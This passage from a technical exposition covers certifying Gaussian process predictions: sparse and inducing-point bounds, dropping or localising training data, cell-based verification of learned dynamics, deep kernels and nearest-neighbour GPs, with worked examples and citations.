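where v(x) is the exact posterior variance. The exact weights satisfy tᵢ = (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))/σ², so the wᵢ would be the exact weights if μ̃ were the exact mean. D measures the distance between the sparse mean and the function Σwᵢk(x, xᵢ), and it is zero only if the two agree. The bound follows because the exact mean minimises a strongly convex criterion, which limits how far from the minimum a function can be if it nearly satisfies the equation for it.

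Computing D requires about N² kernel evaluations but no factorisation, and is done once per model. The variance v(x) is at most k(x, x). If the inducing points are training points, v(x) is also at most the variance of an exact GP trained on those M points alone, which is a tighter limit, since more data never increase the posterior variance. The bound holds for any weights t, so it covers DTC, FIC and the variational method.

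Burt and colleagues point out that a small KL divergence also limits the error in the mean and variance at each input. The divergence between the two predictions at a single x can't exceed the divergence κ between the whole posteriors, so the formula for two Gaussians gives |μ(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ √(2κv(x)). For κ = 0.01, the means differ by at most 0.14 posterior standard deviations. The sparse variance is between 0.81 and 1.21 times the exact variance, a guarantee that the bound based on D does not provide.

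Computing κ exactly requires the log marginal likelihood of the exact model and therefore a full factorisation. An upper limit is available in O(NM²) time:

$$\kappa\le\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{\sigma^2+R}\right).$$

This limit is very pessimistic. With N = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and outputs of unit variance, guaranteeing κ = 0.01 requires R to be at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than the jitter software typically adds. The bound based on D can give the same accuracy for the mean with R around 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the wᵢ behave roughly like independent noise.

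Even this requires many features when there are many inputs. With one input and a length-scale equal to its standard deviation, 17 features would be enough. With ten inputs and the longer length-scale, the calculation gives about 17,000, far more than the 1,000 training points. M would then have to be close to N, and the sparse model would save almost no computation.

For two-class models fitted with the Laplace approximation, a version of this bound holds with √k(x, x) in place of √v(x). Here the wᵢ are the slopes of the log-likelihood at the sparse latent values. For the logistic function, these slopes lie between −1 and 1. If k(x, x) = 1 and the sparse latent mean stays above D throughout the box, the exact Laplace classifier predicts the same class there. The argument does not cover the sparse classifiers of Patanè and colleagues, which are fitted by expectation propagation, because that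 method does not minimise a criterion of this kind.

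## Removing training samples and using local data

Inducing points summarise the training samples. An engineer can also leave samples out, and what a certificate then covers depends on how they do it.

| Operation | Kernel terms per box | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the GP on n samples | n | the refitted model |
| Keep the fitted GP and bound its distant terms by an interval | only the nearby samples | the original model |
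| Fit a separate GP for each region | the region's own samples | each local model in its region |

### Refitting on a subset

Refitting on 100 of 1,000 samples reduces the factorisation from 3.3 × 10⁸ operations to 3.3 × 10⁵. Each box then takes as much computation as with 100 inducing points. But refitting discards the other 900 observations, which an inducing-point model would still use to set its weights.

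How much the refitted model differs from the original depends on how well it predicts the samples it never saw. For a single dropped sample (x_r, y_r) and unchanged kernel parameters, the standard formula for adding an observation gives

$$\mu(x)-\tilde\mu(x)=\frac{\tilde c(x,x_r)}{\sigma^2+\tilde v(x_r)}\,\big(y_r-\tilde\mu(x_r)\big),$$

where μ̃, ṽ and c̃ are the mean, variance and covariance of the refitted model. The covariance is at most √(ṽ(x)ṽ(x_r)) in absolute value. Suppose σ = 0.1, the refitted model misses the dropped sample by 0.1, and ṽ is at most 0.001 there and throughout the box. The two means then differ by at most 0.009, and widening the bounds by that amount gives a certificate for the original model. For 900 dropped samples, the exact correction requires solving a 900 × 900 system, which takes 73% as many operations as the original factorisation.

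A certificate about the unknown function f, rather than the original model, can do without this correction. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume that the noise never exceeds a known size σ_v and prove that

$$|\mu(x)-f(x)|\le\sqrt{v(x)\,(B^2-c)}+\sigma_v\sum_{i}\big|[S\,\mathbf k(x)]_i\big|\quad\text{for every }x.$$

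B is an upper bound on the norm of f. This norm is large for functions that vary quickly compared with the kernel. For a weighted sum of kernel terms with weights a, the squared norm is aᵀKa. The number c is a lower bound on **f**ᵀS**f**, where **f** lists the true function values at the training inputs.

This bound holds for any subset of the samples. In the two-point example with exact observations and B = 2, both observations together show that f(0) lies between −0.77 and 0.77. The observation at −1 alone gives a range from −0.77 to 1.98, which is wider but still correct.

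Reed and colleagues also give a tighter version that holds with a chosen probability. It applies to each input separately, so it does not guarantee that the error stays within the limit everywhere in a box at once.

### Keeping the model and bounding its distant terms

The original model's mean is a sum over all N training points, but over a small region most terms may be close to zero. The following bound, derived from the formula for the mean, uses this. The savings are calculated rather than measured.

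Before the search starts, the program divides the training points into a nearby set and a distant set F. For each distant point, let κᵢ be the largest value of k(x, xᵢ) over the whole region T. For the squared exponential kernel, this value occurs at the point of T closest to xᵢ. Then

$$\Big|\sum_{i\in F}t_i\,k(x,x_i)\Big|\;\le\;\rho=\sum_{i\in F}|t_i|\,\kappa_i\quad\text{for every }x\in T.$$

The program bounds the nearby terms as usual, then subtracts ρ from the lower bound and adds it to the upper bound. The certificate covers the original model because the program uses that model's weights.

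Tang and colleagues also bound small terms by constants, but they decide which terms are small separately in each box. Here the program computes ρ once. Because ρ remains valid in every smaller box, the distant points add no computation per box.

One example has 1,000 training points spread evenly from 0 to 100, a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, and weights with an average size of 8, which is typical for noise σ = 0.1. T is the box from 50 to 51.

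| Cut-off distance from T | Nearby points | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 110 | 0.0001 |

A cut-off of 5 removes 89% of the terms and adds an error far below a tolerance of 0.01. With a cut-off of 4, the search could not reach that tolerance, because splitting boxes does not reduce ρ. For a positive kernel, the program can halve the interval's width by adding up positive and negative weights separately, since a term with a positive weight is never negative.

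The variance has to be handled differently because it is not a single weighted sum. In regression, adding data never increases the variance, so an upper bound on the variance of a GP fitted only to the nearby points, with the same kernel parameters, also holds for the original model. This argument does not give a lower bound.

#### When no point is distant

With a length-scale of 50, even the farthest training point in the example has a kernel term that reaches 0.61. Replacing the same 890 terms with an interval would make ρ more than 4,000, although the mean may stay between −2 and 2.

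Periodic kernels do not fade with distance. In a model of hourly temperatures with a daily period, a measurement from noon a year ago has as much influence on today's noon prediction as one from noon yesterday. Multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared exponential makes old measurements fade, so a cut-off works again.

A less obvious problem is that high-dimensional inputs can all be about the same distance apart. For points drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional unit cube, the average squared distance between two points is 16.7, with a standard deviation of 2. If the length-scale is about the typical distance, 4.1, the kernel values for roughly 95% of pairs lie between 0.54 and 0.68, and no cut-off separates important points from unimportant ones. A length-scale of one makes nearly all kernel values tiny, but then the training data barely affect predictions at new inputs. Real data often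 vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the method may still work there. The program can check this with little computation by calculating ρ before the search.

### Verifying learned dynamics one cell at a time

When engineers do not know the equations of motion for a robot or vehicle, they can use a GP to predict its next state from its current one. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) verify such a system in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* by dividing its state space into a grid of cells.

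For each cell, they bound the mean and variance of the next state with a branch-and-bound search similar to that of Blaas and colleagues. These bounds, together with a bound on the learning error, give a lower and an upper probability of moving from each cell to every other cell. A model checker, a program that tests the resulting model against a formal rule, then identifies the cells from which the system is guaranteed to follow the rule and those from which it is guaranteed to break it. The rest remain undetermined. A rule might require, for example, at least a 95% probability of reaching a goal without touching an obstacle.

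The grid divides only the state space, so every cell uses the same GPs, one for each output coordinate and action, trained on all the data. Jackson and colleagues state that the computation needed to bound each cell, per output and action, is proportional to 2^D·N², where D is the depth of the search and N is the number of training samples. With 200 samples and about 1,600 cells, this step took 482 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per cell. With 2,000 samples and 16,384 cells, the whole verification took 91.2 hours, most of it on this step, which is up to 20 seconds per cell. The time per cell therefore grew by a factor of up to 67 with ten times as many samples, while the formula predicts a factor of 100 at a fixed depth. The two systems and the cell sizes also differed, so the number of samples may not explain all of the increase.

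Cell borders limit how precise the results can be. If the predicted next states from one cell lie partly inside a target cell and partly outside it, the bounds on the probability of that transition are 0 and 1, which hold for any probability. Smaller cells make this less common but increase the number of cells to bound.

#### A gap in the link to the true system

The bound on the learning error requires a limit B on the norm of the true dynamics. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that such constants are usually unknown. Jackson and colleagues propose computing B as the largest absolute value of f in the region, divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value between any two of its points.

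This formula can give a value that is too small. One example is the earlier GP fitted to observations of 0.05 at −0.05 and −0.05 at 0.05, with weights of about 10 and −10. Between these two points, its mean never exceeds 0.05 in absolute value and the kernel never falls below 0.995, so the formula gives B = 0.05, but the actual norm is 1.0. The proof fails because it compares two matrices entry by entry, which does not show that their difference is positive semidefinite.

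B may still be large enough in a particular experiment, but the formula does not prove it. The problem affects only the claim about the true system, not the bounds on the GP or the running times.

### Fitting local models

In *Synergistic Offline-Online Control Synthesis via Local Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) use local data to update a controller while the system runs. They first compute a controller from 200 samples for each of four actions, which takes an hour. At each later step, the program fits a GP to the 75 samples nearest the current state, keeping the global model's kernel parameters. One factorisation takes 140,000 operations, 19 times fewer than with 200 samples.

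The program then recalculates the transition probabilities of nearby cells with the local model and keeps a new interval only if it is tighter. Jackson and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each of several settings. With a global GP updated in the same way, every trial timed out after 24 hours. This is direct evidence that using local data saves time, but the size of the saving can't be calculated from trials that did not finish.

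Local models fitted to different samples can give different intervals at the same input. Keeping the tighter interval is still valid, because both intervals bound the same true dynamics. But all the error bounds must hold at once, so their failure probabilities add up. If each of 100 local bounds fails with probability at most 0.001, they all hold with probability at least 0.9.

A certificate about the deployed models must account for jumps in the prediction, which can occur where the software switches from one model to another at a border. The program has to bound each model over its own region, including the border. For any box that extends into both regions, it has to take the lowest and highest of these bounds. Using the tighter interval would be wrong because it could leave out predictions that the software makes.

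#### Deep kernels on a subset

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, train a neural network on all the data and apply a squared exponential kernel to its output. The GP then predicts from only 400 of 10,000 samples per action for a car with three state coordinates, and from 250 of 50,000 for one with five.

To bound a region, the program encloses the network's output in a box and then applies the GP bounds to that box. The table shows times in minutes for the three-dimensional car, with 20,482 regions at the start. The last column gives the share of the state space still undetermined after the program split the least certain regions twice.

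| Model | Bounding the network | Bounding the kernel | Total | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP | none | 4,866 | 4,876 | 19.9% |
| Deep kernel, all network outputs | 419 | 64 | 489 | 22.9% |
| Deep kernel, one network output | 419 | 9 | 434 | 13.3% |

All three GPs use 400 samples per action, so removing samples does not explain why their speeds differ. Reed and colleagues attribute the difference to the network, which maps the states into a smaller space. The fastest version also gives the kernel one number as input instead of three.

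The subset made the ordinary GP inaccurate, with a largest error of 1.85 over 100,000 test points, compared with 0.09 for the deep kernel with one output. But a deep kernel can be overconfident. For one of the four actions of a two-dimensional system, the true dynamics lay within two standard deviations of the prediction only 21% of the time. Adding a layer to the network or changing its training raised this above 95%. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are a plausible draw from the GP, so a badly trained network can invalidate it.

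For the five-dimensional car, bounding the network over 21,171 regions took 260 minutes, while bounding the kernel took less than six minutes. After two rounds of splitting, 39.5% of the state space was still undetermined. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) applies deep kernels to a spacecraft with six state coordinates, using a worst-case learning error for each region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses inducing points instead and warns that GP inference can become demanding above about 20 dimensions.

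### Nearest neighbours and compact support

A nearest-neighbour GP finds the m training samples nearest to each input and fits an ordinary GP to them. This takes at most O(m³) operations per input, plus the search for neighbours. Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, tested such models on synthetic datasets with more than 10¹¹ samples. They also proved that for fixed m, the mean squared error approaches (1 + 1/m) times the noise variance as the dataset grows. With 100 neighbours, this limit is 1% above the noise variance.

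These results concern prediction. Certification is difficult because the set of neighbours changes within a box. In the two-point example with one neighbour, the model uses the observation at −1 for negative inputs and the one at 1 for positive inputs. Its mean jumps from 0.61 to −0.61 at 0, while the mean of the full GP passes smoothly through zero. So no box containing inputs on both sides of 0, however small the box, can be certified for δ = 1. With more neighbours, the jumps are usually smaller because each change replaces only one of the farthest neighbours.

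A valid bound has to cover every set of neighbours that can occur in the box. With ten samples per unit length, 20 neighbours and a box one unit wide, ten samples are neighbours of every input in the box and another 20 are neighbours of only some inputs. In one dimension the neighbours are always consecutive samples, so only about 11 sets occur, rather than the 184,756 that would be possible if any ten of those 20 samples could complete a set. A program can solve a small system for each set that occurs, bound the resulting mean over the whole box and keep the lowest value.

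With more inputs, the borders between sets are flat surfaces halfway between pairs of samples. They usually cross a box at an angle, so the program cannot avoid them by cutting the box along its coordinates. The number of sets can also grow quickly with the number of inputs. The method could plausibly work for a few inputs and small boxes, but its prediction speed does not show how long certification would take.

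Compactly supported kernels, as in gp2Scale, avoid the jumps because each kernel term falls continuously to zero at its cut-off radius and the weights are the same everywhere. In the evenly spaced example, a radius of 5 leaves 110 points for a box one unit wide. The interval method with a cut-off of 5 needs the same number of points but also introduces the error ρ.

With long-range terms in the kernel, the program does not always have to include distant training points when it bounds the mean over a box. The simplest such term that Noack and colleagues add has the form g(x)g(xᵢ), where g is zero outside chosen regions. It contributes g(x)·Σtᵢg(xᵢ) to the mean. The sum does not depend on x, so the program can compute it once after fitting and then only has to bound g over each box. If another kernel multiplies this term, the sum depends on x, and the program has to include the distant points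 again.
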